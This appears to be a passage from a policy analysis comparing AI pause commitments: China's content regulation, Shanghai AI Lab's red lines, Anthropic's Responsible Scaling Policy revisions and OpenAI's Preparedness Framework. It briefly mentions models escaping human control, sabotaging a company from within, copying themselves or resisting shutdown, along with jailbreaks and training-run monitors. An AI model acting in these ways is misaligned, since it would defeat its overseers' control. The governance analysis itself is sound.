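The officials who worry about content also have more power than the people who worry about runaway AI. The CAC built its algorithm registry for recommendation systems in 2022 and could extend it to chatbots a year later. China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, has no comparable role. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that it mainly represented China abroad and showed few signs of testing models or imposing requirements at home. Its leaders include scientists who seem sincerely concerned about catastrophe. The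 paper suggests that the government probably supports them mostly because it wants to take part in global discussions, while its immediate priority is growth.

Content is also much easier to test, which helps explain why officials wrote the political rule first. An official can read a chatbot's answer about Taiwan and mark it right or wrong. Nobody has an equally direct test for whether a model would resist human control, so a strict rule against it would put a regulator in the NRC's position at Davis-Besse, unable to measure what the rule covers. That difficulty doesn't excuse having no rule, since companies elsewhere use rough tests of dangerous abilities as triggers.

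Limits on content also give up less than limits on dangerous abilities might. A company that fails the content test can add filters, retrain the model and apply again, and China still gets the technology. A limit on dangerous abilities might mean doing without the model, which would be awkward for a government that wants more than 70% adoption of AI agents and similar products by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, under the "AI+" programme that Lee describes. In the terms of the earlier worked example, a limit on content gives up little benefit for each unit of political risk it removes, so China's leaders would probably choose it even if they were only weighing benefits against risks.

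A defender of the system could say it is still at an early stage. The CAC already has a registry, a testing routine and the power to block a launch, and it could add a test for help with biological weapons to the list of 31 risks faster than most governments could pass a law. The CAC and other agencies took some steps in that direction in May 2026, when they issued guidelines on AI agents. The guidelines require developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, according to The Straits Times. Users are supposed to keep the final say over an agent's decisions.

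Sceptics doubt that the regulator would use these powers for the same purpose as a foreign safety institute. The Jamestown Foundation (2025) noted that the second version of the governance framework, which discusses AI escaping human control, also lists "seizing discourse power and agenda-setting power in cyberspace" among the dangers. When Xi calls for human control of AI, Lee asks whose control he means. China Media Project argues that this kind of safety policy is itself a danger, because one of the catastrophes AI safety researchers warn about is an authoritarian government that can shape what AI models tell people.

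These readings are compatible, since a government can fear both unrest and runaway AI, and the same officials may be responsible for preventing both. So far, though, only the fear of unrest has produced a test that companies must pass before launch.

### Does the balance move with the economy?

If China's leaders weigh control against growth, their policy should change when growth becomes more or less urgent, just as the manager in the worked example switched from delay to release when the benefits doubled. Singer and Sheehan argue that this has happened over four eras of AI policy since 2017. In their account, leaders loosen the rules to promote growth when they feel that China is technologically weak, and reassert control when they feel that it is strong.

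| Era | Economy | China's view of its own AI | Policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Go-Go, 2017 to early 2020 | Growth of about 6.5% a year | Catching up | Heavy investment, minimal regulation |
| Crackdown, 2020 to late 2022 | Growth of 2.3% in 2020, 8.4% in 2021 | Level with the US or ahead in key areas | Fines, investigations, rules on algorithms and deepfakes |
| Catch-Up, late 2022 to early 2025 | Growth of 3.1% in 2022, 5.4% in 2023; youth unemployment of 21.3% in June 2023 | Behind, after ChatGPT | Softer rules on generative AI, national AI law delayed |
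| Crossroads, from early 2025 | Weak economy, venture capital for AI start-ups down by almost half | Competitive again, after DeepSeek | Labelling rules and closer oversight, but also a push for adoption |

The Catch-Up era is their best evidence. The CAC softened its draft within three months, while unemployment was high and the property sector was in crisis. The NDRC, which handles economic planning, was second of the seven bodies to sign the final rules, after the CAC, and the order of signing matters in Chinese bureaucracy. Zhang Linghan, a leading legal scholar, used a saying from Party circles in the title of an analysis of the change: "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." Someone who accepts that can justify loosening a safety rule on security grounds.

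Economic growth on its own explains the other eras less well. The economy grew steadily in the Go-Go era, when regulation was lightest, and the crackdown began in 2020, a year of very low growth. Leaders' confidence in Chinese technology explains these eras better. They regulated lightly in 2017 and again after ChatGPT, when they thought China was behind, and more heavily when they thought it had caught up. But Singer and Sheehan drew the boundaries between the eras in hindsight, and four eras are too few to separate the effect of confidence from the effects of growth or other causes, such as Xi's campaign against the wealth of technology companies.

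The Crossroads era is a better test because the two factors point in different directions for the first time. So far the results are mixed. In 2025 the government introduced compulsory labels for AI-generated content and reportedly screened investors who wanted to meet DeepSeek's managers, but it also pressed local governments and state companies to adopt AI. The NDRC's November 2026 announcement revives the kind of comprehensive law the government put off during the Catch-Up era, as would be expected if confidence had returned.

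As circumstances changed, officials adjusted the parts of the policy that they treat as a balance, but they kept the political precondition. The CAC relaxed its demands on training data in 2023 but kept the security assessment, the filing requirement and the ban on subversive content. Singer and Sheehan suggest that officials may have become more relaxed about chatbots because each user gets a separate answer, so a slip about Tiananmen does less damage than a post that millions of people share. The regulator still checks for such slips before launch.

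In *Balancing AI Innovation and Security in China*, Yao (2025), a researcher at Fudan University, describes the same flexibility more favorably. Yao calls the approach "two hands, both strong", with one hand advancing development and the other safeguarding security. On this view, rules that change with the technology are a strength. In many cases they are, such as when regulators drop an announced standard for training data that is impossible to meet. But Yao also writes that improper governance could stifle innovation, and that risks could spiral out of control if innovation runs ahead. Someone pursuing both goals therefore still has to choose which of these two errors to risk.

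### What Chinese companies and institutes promise

Chinese companies have promised less than the state requires of them on content, and less than several Western companies have on dangerous abilities. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the original signatories of the Seoul commitments, which include a promise to stop. None of the twelve safety frameworks METR had counted by December 2025 came from a Chinese company.

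Most of the leading developers instead signed a domestic AI safety pledge, coordinated by an industry alliance, in December 2024. The signatories included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Zhipu (China Media Project counts 17 in all, Singer and Sheehan 16). Singer and Sheehan see substantial similarities to the Seoul text, and the two do share some terms, such as a promise to have testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. But the pledge omits the Seoul provisions on stopping. It sets no capability threshold and doesn't commit a company to hold back a model that fails its tests, so the other questions about a pause commitment don't arise.

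The meaning of even the testing promise depends on how the companies understood the word *anquan*. China Media Project points out that ten of the 17 signatories contributed to the CAC's standards, which include questions about national unity, and concludes that the companies probably understood "AI safety and security" in a similar way. That may underrate them, because DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for frontier risks without publishing the results, according to Lee, and a company that only wanted to satisfy the CAC would have little reason to do so. But outsiders can't learn from unpublished tests whether a model reached a dangerous level or what the company did about it. Lee adds that developers usually worry more about breaking political rules, which could end their business, than about a future capability threshold.

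The nearest thing to a pause commitment in China comes from researchers. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, published a risk framework with "yellow lines" and "red lines". It draws on what the laboratory calls the AI-45° Law, the principle that developers should raise a model's safety as fast as its capability, following the diagonal on a graph of the two. This resembles the official talk of giving development and safety equal weight, but the yellow and red lines are firmer.

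In a technical report, the laboratory used the framework to sort recent models into three zones. Developers may deploy green-zone models with routine monitoring, but yellow-zone models need stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. For red-zone models, developers should suspend development, deployment or both. The testers found no model in the red zone, but they could not rule out that most were in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks. The same uncertainty led several Western developers to add safeguards in 2025.

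This gives good answers to two of the six questions, what should stop and what triggers the stop, but much weaker answers on who decides and who enforces. The laboratory could apply the red lines to the models it trains itself, but neither it nor Concordia AI can order Alibaba or DeepSeek to suspend anything. If the state made the lines part of the filing regime, a regulator could enforce them as a precondition. Until then they are advice to developers from a community that Lee judges to have far less authority than the security and industrial ministries.

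## How did Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy change what would make it stop?

Unlike the Shanghai framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) applies only to the company that wrote it, so Anthropic can follow it without anyone else's permission. Anthropic has published nine versions since September 2023. In the first, it promised to pause whenever its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. In version 3.4, in force since July 2026, it promises to delay only in two situations that depend on its competitors. Otherwise, it promises to explain whether it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks.

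### Safety levels and the first pause clause

In version 1.0, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which it based loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. ASL-1 covered systems that obviously couldn't cause a catastrophe, such as a program that only plays chess. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It put its own models of the time at ASL-2, because they showed early signs of dangerous knowledge but were too unreliable to be much use to an attacker. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks testing for an early ability to copy itself and survive on its own.

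Levels above the first required both containment and deployment measures. Anthropic had to have the containment measures, mainly security against theft, in place before it trained an ASL-3 model. It needed the deployment measures before anyone, including its own staff, used the model. One deployment measure was a test in which world-class experts had to try to get dangerous help from the model and fail. Anthropic committed to stop making its models more capable, to delay deploying them, or both, "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with the safeguards for the relevant level.

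To find out in time, Anthropic planned to test a model each time its effective compute grew fourfold. (Effective compute is roughly the computing power that training the model would have taken without improvements in technique.) It aimed to design tests that would give a warning at a sixth of the effective compute at which the danger began. If the danger begins at 60 units, for example, the warning should come at 10. A model that triggers no warning at 9.9 units has its next test at 39.6, well short of 60.

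If a test triggered a warning and the containment measures weren't ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. It could resume if it found the test too cautious, but only after writing new tests and getting the board to approve the change. If the model really was close to the next level, training would stay paused until the measures were in place. If the model had already passed that level, the company would lock down the weights and consider deleting them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

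Competitors made little difference to these rules. In a footnote about avoiding a "race to the bottom", Anthropic wrote that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to" pose one. Anthropic thus rejected the marginal-risk argument. The one exception was the escape clause for an "extreme emergency". Anthropic gave the example of a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, where AI would help with defence. Even then, the company would loosen its restrictions only in consultation with governments. A commercial rival with weak safeguards would not obviously have counted as such an emergency.

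The policy had two larger gaps. Anthropic had not yet defined ASL-4, though it promised to do so before training an ASL-3 model. And the board could amend any part of the document after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic set up as a check on itself.

### A stricter test and a wider exception

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) uses more language about balance than the first version. Anthropic wrote that it wanted to "balance innovation with safety", and that it had weighed risks and benefits when it developed its standards. But a company can weigh risks and benefits when it sets a limit and still treat that limit as a constraint, and in one respect version 2 was stricter. Under version 1, the safeguards depended on a test giving a warning, whereas version 2 required Anthropic to make a positive case that a model was far enough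 below a capability threshold. If it couldn't, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold" and apply the next level of safeguards.

Version 2 also gave managers more ways to avoid a pause. If the ASL-3 safeguards weren't ready, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of implementing the policy, could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. These could include blocking certain answers or storing the weights on an isolated network. If no interim measure was good enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model or delete its weights. It would also pause training of any model at least as capable until the company had the required security. Anthropic expected to need these stronger restrictions only rarely.

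The trigger for a pause became harder to check from outside. Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer because the science of testing was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be. It also stopped specifying its tests in advance because the most accurate ones changed too often for the board to approve each of them. Both reasons are sensible, but outsiders could no longer compare a test result with a published number to see whether Anthropic should have paused.

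The more important change was in a footnote to the rules for amending the policy. It allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this created a serious risk for the world. The justification was that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small", the argument Anthropic had rejected in version 1. Anthropic could now do this without an extreme emergency and without consulting governments first, but it had to acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own models, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

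Suppose a rival releases a poorly guarded model that can help a novice build a biological weapon, and Anthropic has a similar model. Under version 1 of the policy, Anthropic would still have needed its full ASL-3 safeguards to release its model. Under version 2, it could argue that another model of this kind would make little difference, and release it with weaker safeguards.

### The first use of ASL-3

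Anthropic first applied the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, after two amendments that loosened its obligations. In March, version 2.1 dropped Anthropic's promise to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below. Anthropic said that dangerous abilities don't emerge in neat groups, and that it would instead review all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

On 14 May, days before the activation, version 2.2 narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The standard had covered theft by employees, except for "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". It now excluded all sophisticated insiders and anyone working for a state. Anthropic called this a "minor revision" in its log of updates.

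Anthropic gave its reasons in the changelog. The danger from ASL-3 models was that large numbers of people might get weapons advice from an unguarded model. That was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the safeguards on almost any request, than through theft, and few employees could steal a model anyway. The main worry about models that automate AI research was that they might sabotage the company from within, which doesn't require theft. The argument is plausible, but it underrates insider theft, because even one employee who published the weights would give everyone an unguarded model.

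The timing fits the redefinition hypothesis, that people reinterpret a standard when they are about to have to meet it. Karnofsky (2026) had helped to develop if-then commitments, and he joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on the policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he recalls that employees disagreed about what ASL-3 security meant. Some believed that even a skilled engineer with authorised access to the weights shouldn't be able to steal them. He thinks Anthropic couldn't realistically have achieved this in the time it had. If those employees had read the standard correctly, Anthropic had to either delay its model or change the standard.

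The activation itself was more cautious. Anthropic acted because it could no longer make a good case that its model was under the biological threshold, though it hadn't established that the model was over it. Anthropic said in its announcement that models take longer to assess as they approach a threshold, and that acting early would simplify releases and let it improve the safeguards with experience. Nine months later, Karnofsky wrote, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite a well-resourced controlled trial. A rule that made critics prove the risk was high would not have required Anthropic to act.

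Karnofsky credits the policy with making Anthropic's models more resistant to jailbreaks. The company had to build classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers for weapons content. It also had to get engineers to run them in every product, handle complaints from customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked, and make sure partners used them too. He isn't certain it was worth the effort. But the policy made a growing company do difficult safety work that many of its departments might have put off. Because the safeguards were ready, the company didn't have to stop.

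### Version 3 and the risk-benefit determination

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could help expert-backed teams create new biological weapons, Anthropic plans to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 and extend them to more uses. Its recommendation for the industry is much more demanding. Developers should make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers are unlikely to misuse or steal the model, which would probably require security that can resist state hackers. Anthropic says of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

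Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals for its own safety work. It grades its progress in public but says the goals are "not hard commitments". It has promised to avoid making a goal easier simply because the company missed it.

Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its released models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks. Each report includes a "risk-benefit determination", in which the company explains whether and why it believes the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. This procedure clearly fits the balance framing because it sets no level of risk that would be too high whatever the benefits.

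If Anthropic concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and it relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must compare its safeguards with its competitors', explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the marginal-risk argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. Under version 2, the chief executive and the officer had to tell these bodies about a decision to deploy before acting on it, but didn't need their approval. Either body can now veto the argument that Anthropic is most likely to use when competition is fierce.

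### When Anthropic still promises to delay

Appendix A of version 3 describes three situations involving "highly capable" models and what Anthropic will do in each. Version 3.0 defined these models as ones that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one.

- Anthropic is in the lead. It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
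- Competitors are all safe. Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of this kind. It will delay as needed until its own safety measures are at least as good as theirs.
- A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost. Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

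Suppose Anthropic and one reckless competitor are both about to build a highly capable model. Neither promise to delay applies, because Anthropic isn't in the lead and not every competitor is safe, but a pause would matter most in this kind of race.

The new version also treats uncertainty differently. In version 2, uncertainty about a model led Anthropic to add safeguards. Now, uncertainty about other companies makes it harder for anyone to show that Anthropic has to delay, because Appendix A requires clear or strong evidence about them. Those companies keep much of their work secret, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information and will have to use its best judgement.

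On 2 April 2026, in version 3.1 of the policy, Anthropic added a sentence to the appendix saying that it would "strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" to make its models safer even in situations the appendix doesn't cover. Managers could comply by discussing a pause and deciding against it, and the sentence doesn't specify what would trigger that discussion. Still, it describes the November 2026 delay better than any threshold does, since Amodei didn't cite a threshold.

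The definition of a highly capable model has changed too. In version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model qualifies if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because AI is doing the research. Anthropic explains that if a year's progress normally multiplies effective scale by 9, a doubled pace would multiply it by 81 (9 × 9).

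Version 3.4 also addresses a harder case, in which progress would have slowed to half its usual pace but AI systems doing research bring it back to normal. Anthropic would not consider the second condition met, even though AI had doubled the speed, because there could be good reason to expect the trend to continue rather than accelerate. That is a reasonable view of when runaway progress begins, but the definition determines when the promises to delay apply, and Anthropic revised it twice in less than five months. The company acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

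The six questions about pause commitments give different answers for the three generations of the policy.

| | Version 1.0 | Versions 2.0 and 2.2 | Versions 3.0 and 3.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What stops? | Training, deployment or both | Deployment, and training of equally capable models | Development and deployment, "as needed" |
| What triggers it? | A test gives a warning and safeguards aren't ready | Anthropic can't show that a model is below a threshold, and neither full nor interim safeguards are ready (2.2 requires less security) | A highly capable model lacks a strong safety argument while Anthropic leads, or has weaker safety than its rivals when they are all safe |
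| Who decides? | Mostly unstated; the board approves changes to the tests | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two, plus the board and the Trust if marginal risk is a major argument |
| What ends it? | Safeguards are in place, or the board approves new tests | Required safeguards, or interim ones that are as good | A strong safety argument, parity with rivals, or loss of the lead |
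| Which exceptions? | Extreme emergency | A rival near or past a threshold without equivalent safeguards | No separate clause, but a reckless rival close behind means no duty to delay |
| Who can enforce it? | Nobody outside the company | Nobody outside; an outsider reviews procedures about once a year | Nobody outside; outsiders also review some Risk Reports |

Since version 3.2, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers. The reviewers can criticise Anthropic publicly but can't stop a model. Anthropic describes the RSP as voluntary and covers its legal duties, such as those under California's AI safety law, in separate documents.

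### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy

When it announced version 3, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. Its tests could not show whether the biological risk was low or high, and this "zone of ambiguity" left it with a weak case for asking governments or rivals to act. American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth and away from safety rules. And a single company might find it impossible to meet the requirements of the higher levels. Anthropic cited a report by the research institute RAND, which describes the highest standard of security for model weights as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but thought that this would defeat the purpose of the policy. In the policy, it added that if one careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace.

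According to Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would cross the next thresholds within two years. He saw no way to protect the weights from state hackers by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. Everyone therefore knew that declaring a threshold crossed could be extremely damaging. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

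This is first-hand evidence that a trigger with serious consequences for a company can distort the judgement of the people who apply it. Karnofsky had reason to stress the faults of a policy he was replacing, but this fault was also awkward for Anthropic's own adviser to admit. Anthropic could have kept the pause instead of removing it, and let someone outside the company judge whether a model had crossed the threshold, as the NRC does when it decides whether a reactor may restart. Karnofsky would still have objected, because he thought a long pause by Anthropic alone would be a bad idea whoever ordered it.

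Version 3 still gives managers a reason to avoid declaring a model highly capable, because Anthropic may then have to delay under Appendix A. For other risks, they can now report bad news with fewer consequences. The higher risk rating of August 2026 fits Karnofsky's argument, but it didn't require Anthropic to stop anything.

Karnofsky also defends weighing safety against business interests in general. He wants "the most risk reduction we can get per unit of business pain", which is the inverse of the shadow price in the worked example. He thinks a rule that demands large sacrifices for small gains in safety encourages people to follow its wording but ignore its purpose, and may turn them against safety work altogether. He says the goals of such policies were to make companies work harder on safeguards, to try out practices that regulators could later require, and to build agreement about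 the risks, and that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal.

Anthropic could instead have kept the old policy and used the escape clause if needed. Karnofsky grants that this wouldn't obviously have been wrong. But employees would have had two incompatible plans to work from, and he thought using the clause at the last moment would teach other companies that they could drop a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient. Critics thought version 3 had taught companies much the same thing.

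### The charge of a broken promise

The critics had good evidence that Anthropic had presented the pause as a real commitment. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, Anthropic called the pause commitment perhaps "the most notable aspect" of a policy it was "unilaterally adopting". The blogger thezvi collected other examples in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. When someone complained online that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and quoted the pause clause. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to a mast, like Ulysses sailing past the Sirens.

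Anthropic's defenders can point out that the company always reserved the right to revise the policy. Hubinger later said he had claimed only that the policy drew clear lines, not that they would never move. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, an outside review posted on LessWrong before version 3, called Anthropic's presentation misleading because the policy did not strictly require a pause. Karnofsky concedes that it was easy to get the impression that the commitment was binding, and that Anthropic is responsible for that.

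Few of these critics wanted Anthropic to keep the old rules. Habryka called the rules unworkable and agreed with abandoning them, but thought that people who break promises should still answer for it. According to thezvi, Anthropic deserved credit for announcing the change before it had to break the old rule, but people had relied on the promise and now had less reason to trust the next one. Sam Bowman, another Anthropic researcher, replied that the company had misjudged how favourable the political environment would be by 2026, and that the new commitments to transparency still mattered to some extent.

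In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for GovAI, which researches AI governance, Williams and Freund gave a mixed assessment of the policy. Their first reaction was rather negative. They thought that dropping the pause made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also thought that a pause would have been a credible warning, and that a Risk Report in which Anthropic called the risk unacceptable and then justified release would attract much less attention. They worried that other companies would weaken their own commitments without becoming any more transparent.

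They became more positive on a closer reading. Anthropic hadn't lowered any existing safeguard, and no other leading company explained its decisions about internal models in such a structured way. They had also doubted that Anthropic would ever really pause, and preferred an honest policy to a promise it wouldn't keep. But they noted that the company still largely judges its own work. It could have made more unconditional promises without giving up much, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or a board vote before it releases any model above a certain level of ability.

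### From constraint to balance

Williams and Freund describe the old commitments as conditional in principle because of the escape clause. That is accurate for version 2, under which an ordinary competitor's actions could release Anthropic from its safeguards. It is much less true of version 1. That version's exception covered something close to a global emergency, and it expressly ruled out using other companies' dangerous models as an excuse. So the condition that Anthropic stated openly in 2026 dates from October 2024, when the company put it in a footnote.

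Anthropic's right to amend the policy doesn't show that the pause was always optional either. Anthropic can amend version 3.4 in the same way, so if the right to amend made a promise empty, its promises about Risk Reports and board approval would be empty too. An amendment also requires a board vote and a public explanation, which managers might want to avoid.

Version 3 stated the old condition plainly, but it also changed Anthropic's default. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start from a high standard, which it could lower if rivals were careless. It now starts from a lower standard and will raise it only if rivals are careful or it has a clear lead. Suppose the company has finished a model, expects large revenue from it and has inconclusive test results. Under version 1, once a test had given a warning, it would have had to pause unless its safeguards were ready or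 it could show that the test was too cautious. Under version 2, it would have had to treat the model as dangerous and either add safeguards or invoke the footnote. Under version 3, unless Appendix A applies, two executives decide whether the benefits justify the risks.

The change moved the policy from constraint to balance, though some constraints remain. Anthropic promises to keep its ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals do, and Appendix A would require a delay if the company had a clear lead. Williams and Freund find it unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it couldn't meet its unconditional promises.

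How much the change matters in practice depends on whether Anthropic would have obeyed the old rule. Karnofsky thinks no leading company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. Hubinger once thought there was a substantial chance that the commitments would force Anthropic to pause at some point. Habryka set up a prediction market on the question, and by April 2026 it stood at about 0%, according to thezvi. But the one time a model came close enough to a threshold to require stronger safeguards, Anthropic had them ready. Anthropic replaced the rule when its leaders expected to reach the next threshold within about two years and had no realistic way to prepare for it without slowing down.

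## How firmly do the other companies promise to stop?

Anthropic also signed the Seoul commitments of May 2024, in which sixteen companies promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below their thresholds. This constraint covers training as well as release, but it doesn't list internal use separately, so a company that takes "deploy" to mean selling a product could exclude internal use.

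The promise is only as strict as the thresholds, and each company sets its own. According to the UK government's announcement, companies would take advice on them from trusted actors, including their home governments "as appropriate". The commitments allow a company to proceed if it assesses that the remaining risk is below the threshold, so the same company sets the threshold, tests the model and judges whether the risk is low enough. Only the safety framework a company published afterwards shows what it has promised in practice.

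Some companies that signed at Seoul haven't published a safety framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study by SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, lists six, including Mistral AI and Zhipu. IBM and Samsung also signed, but they are not among these six or the twelve companies whose frameworks SaferAI assessed. Of the companies that did publish a framework, OpenAI has the most detailed rules on stopping.

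### OpenAI's "Critical" threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. In biology, for example, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in making a known biological threat, and Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one.

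The High threshold mainly restricts release. OpenAI won't deploy a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It also requires security controls during development. If a model is rated High in cybersecurity, OpenAI requires safeguards against misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal use, because a model that can break into computer systems might also escape OpenAI's own controls.

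The Critical threshold applies to training, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. This is a stricter constraint than most companies offer. But OpenAI had not written the Critical standard when it published the framework in April 2025, so if it reached the threshold, it would be drafting the conditions for ending its own pause while holding a valuable model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a blog post, points out that OpenAI hadn't worked out its response to Critical capabilities and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

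One of OpenAI's triggers could also come late. OpenAI rates a model Critical in AI self-improvement if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if for several months it produces each new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the faster pace, so it could train about three new generations in three months before the second condition was clearly met. OpenAI calls this condition a lagging indicator, and a pause that depended on it would probably start too late to prevent much.

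OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, but it did not. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company determined on 7 August that its Astra model might have Critical abilities in cybersecurity. Later that month, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework now that models were approaching or reaching its thresholds. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the August determination, still citing the existing framework.

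The redefinition hypothesis predicts that a company will rewrite a rule just as it starts to apply. OpenAI also had an innocent reason to do so here, since the old framework left the Critical standard blank and the company had to fill it in. The company paused some training and let other work on Astra continue under stricter security. Whether this counted as halting development depends on whether OpenAI had specified an adequate standard by then, and the framework leaves that judgement to OpenAI.

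Some practices OpenAI has announced since are firmer than the framework. A new system monitors training runs and tests in which models use tools. If it flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Like the shutdown rule for reactors, this procedure makes stopping the default and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. However, it applies only to a single run or test, not to whether the company should go on developing the model.

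In late September OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further. It says that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, a precondition on training that few companies have. But OpenAI described full safety cases (evidence-based arguments that the risk is acceptable) as an "aspirational north star" and was still working on a framework to codify the practice. In November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for research, internal use and release.

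OpenAI also has a separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, with risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Preparedness Framework has no Critical threshold for either, so its instruction to halt development doesn't apply to them directly. It lists several abilities related to loss of control, such as a model copying itself or resisting shutdown, as subjects for further research.

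### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the sentence "we may adjust our requirements", but the framework limits when and how OpenAI can do this. OpenAI must rigorously confirm the rival's release, assess that lowering its own safeguards won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and acknowledge the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim. Anthropic's 2024 footnote didn't require its safeguards to stay more protective than a rival's.

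Suppose OpenAI normally requires safeguards that block 99 out of 100 attempts to get weapons advice. A rival then releases an equally capable model whose safeguards block only 60. Anyone who wants the advice can get it from the rival, so OpenAI could argue that lowering its standard to 70 would add little risk. OpenAI would still be more protective than its rival, but 30 attempts in 100 would succeed instead of one.

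The condition about overall risk is therefore easiest to meet when the world is already in the most danger. The clause also covers Critical models, so a reckless rival could lower the standard that OpenAI's safeguards have to meet, making it easier for OpenAI to end a halt in development.

Competitors can influence OpenAI's decisions even if the company never invokes its competitor clause. When its Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the "baseline risk from other deployments" by other companies. The clause's conditions don't apply to this ordinary judgement. The group might therefore conclude that weaker safeguards are sufficient because similar models are already available, without OpenAI changing any requirement.

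OpenAI's leadership can decide without the group, but a board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. SaferAI found a board committee with comparable authority at only one other company, Naver.

### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind and Meta also consider what other companies' models can do, but they do so in deciding whether a model is dangerous in the first place. (The wording for Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI comes from the versions that SaferAI and METR compared, which date from 2025, and the companies may have changed them since.)

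Meta's duty to stop applies if a model would "uniquely enable" one of its threat scenarios, such as a fully automated attack on a large company's well-protected computer network. If a rival's model could already carry out such an attack, Meta's model would not uniquely enable it, and Meta would have no duty to stop. OpenAI's biological threshold avoids this problem by comparing a model with the tools available in 2021. A rival's new release can therefore affect the safeguards, but not whether OpenAI's model has crossed the threshold.

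Once a model meets Meta's trigger, Meta promises fairly firmly to withhold it or, at the Critical level, to stop developing it. Access to a Critical model is "strictly limited to a small number of experts", so some internal use can continue. The condition for ending the pause is less demanding than it sounds, because Meta aims to reduce the risk to "moderate levels" but doesn't define "moderate".

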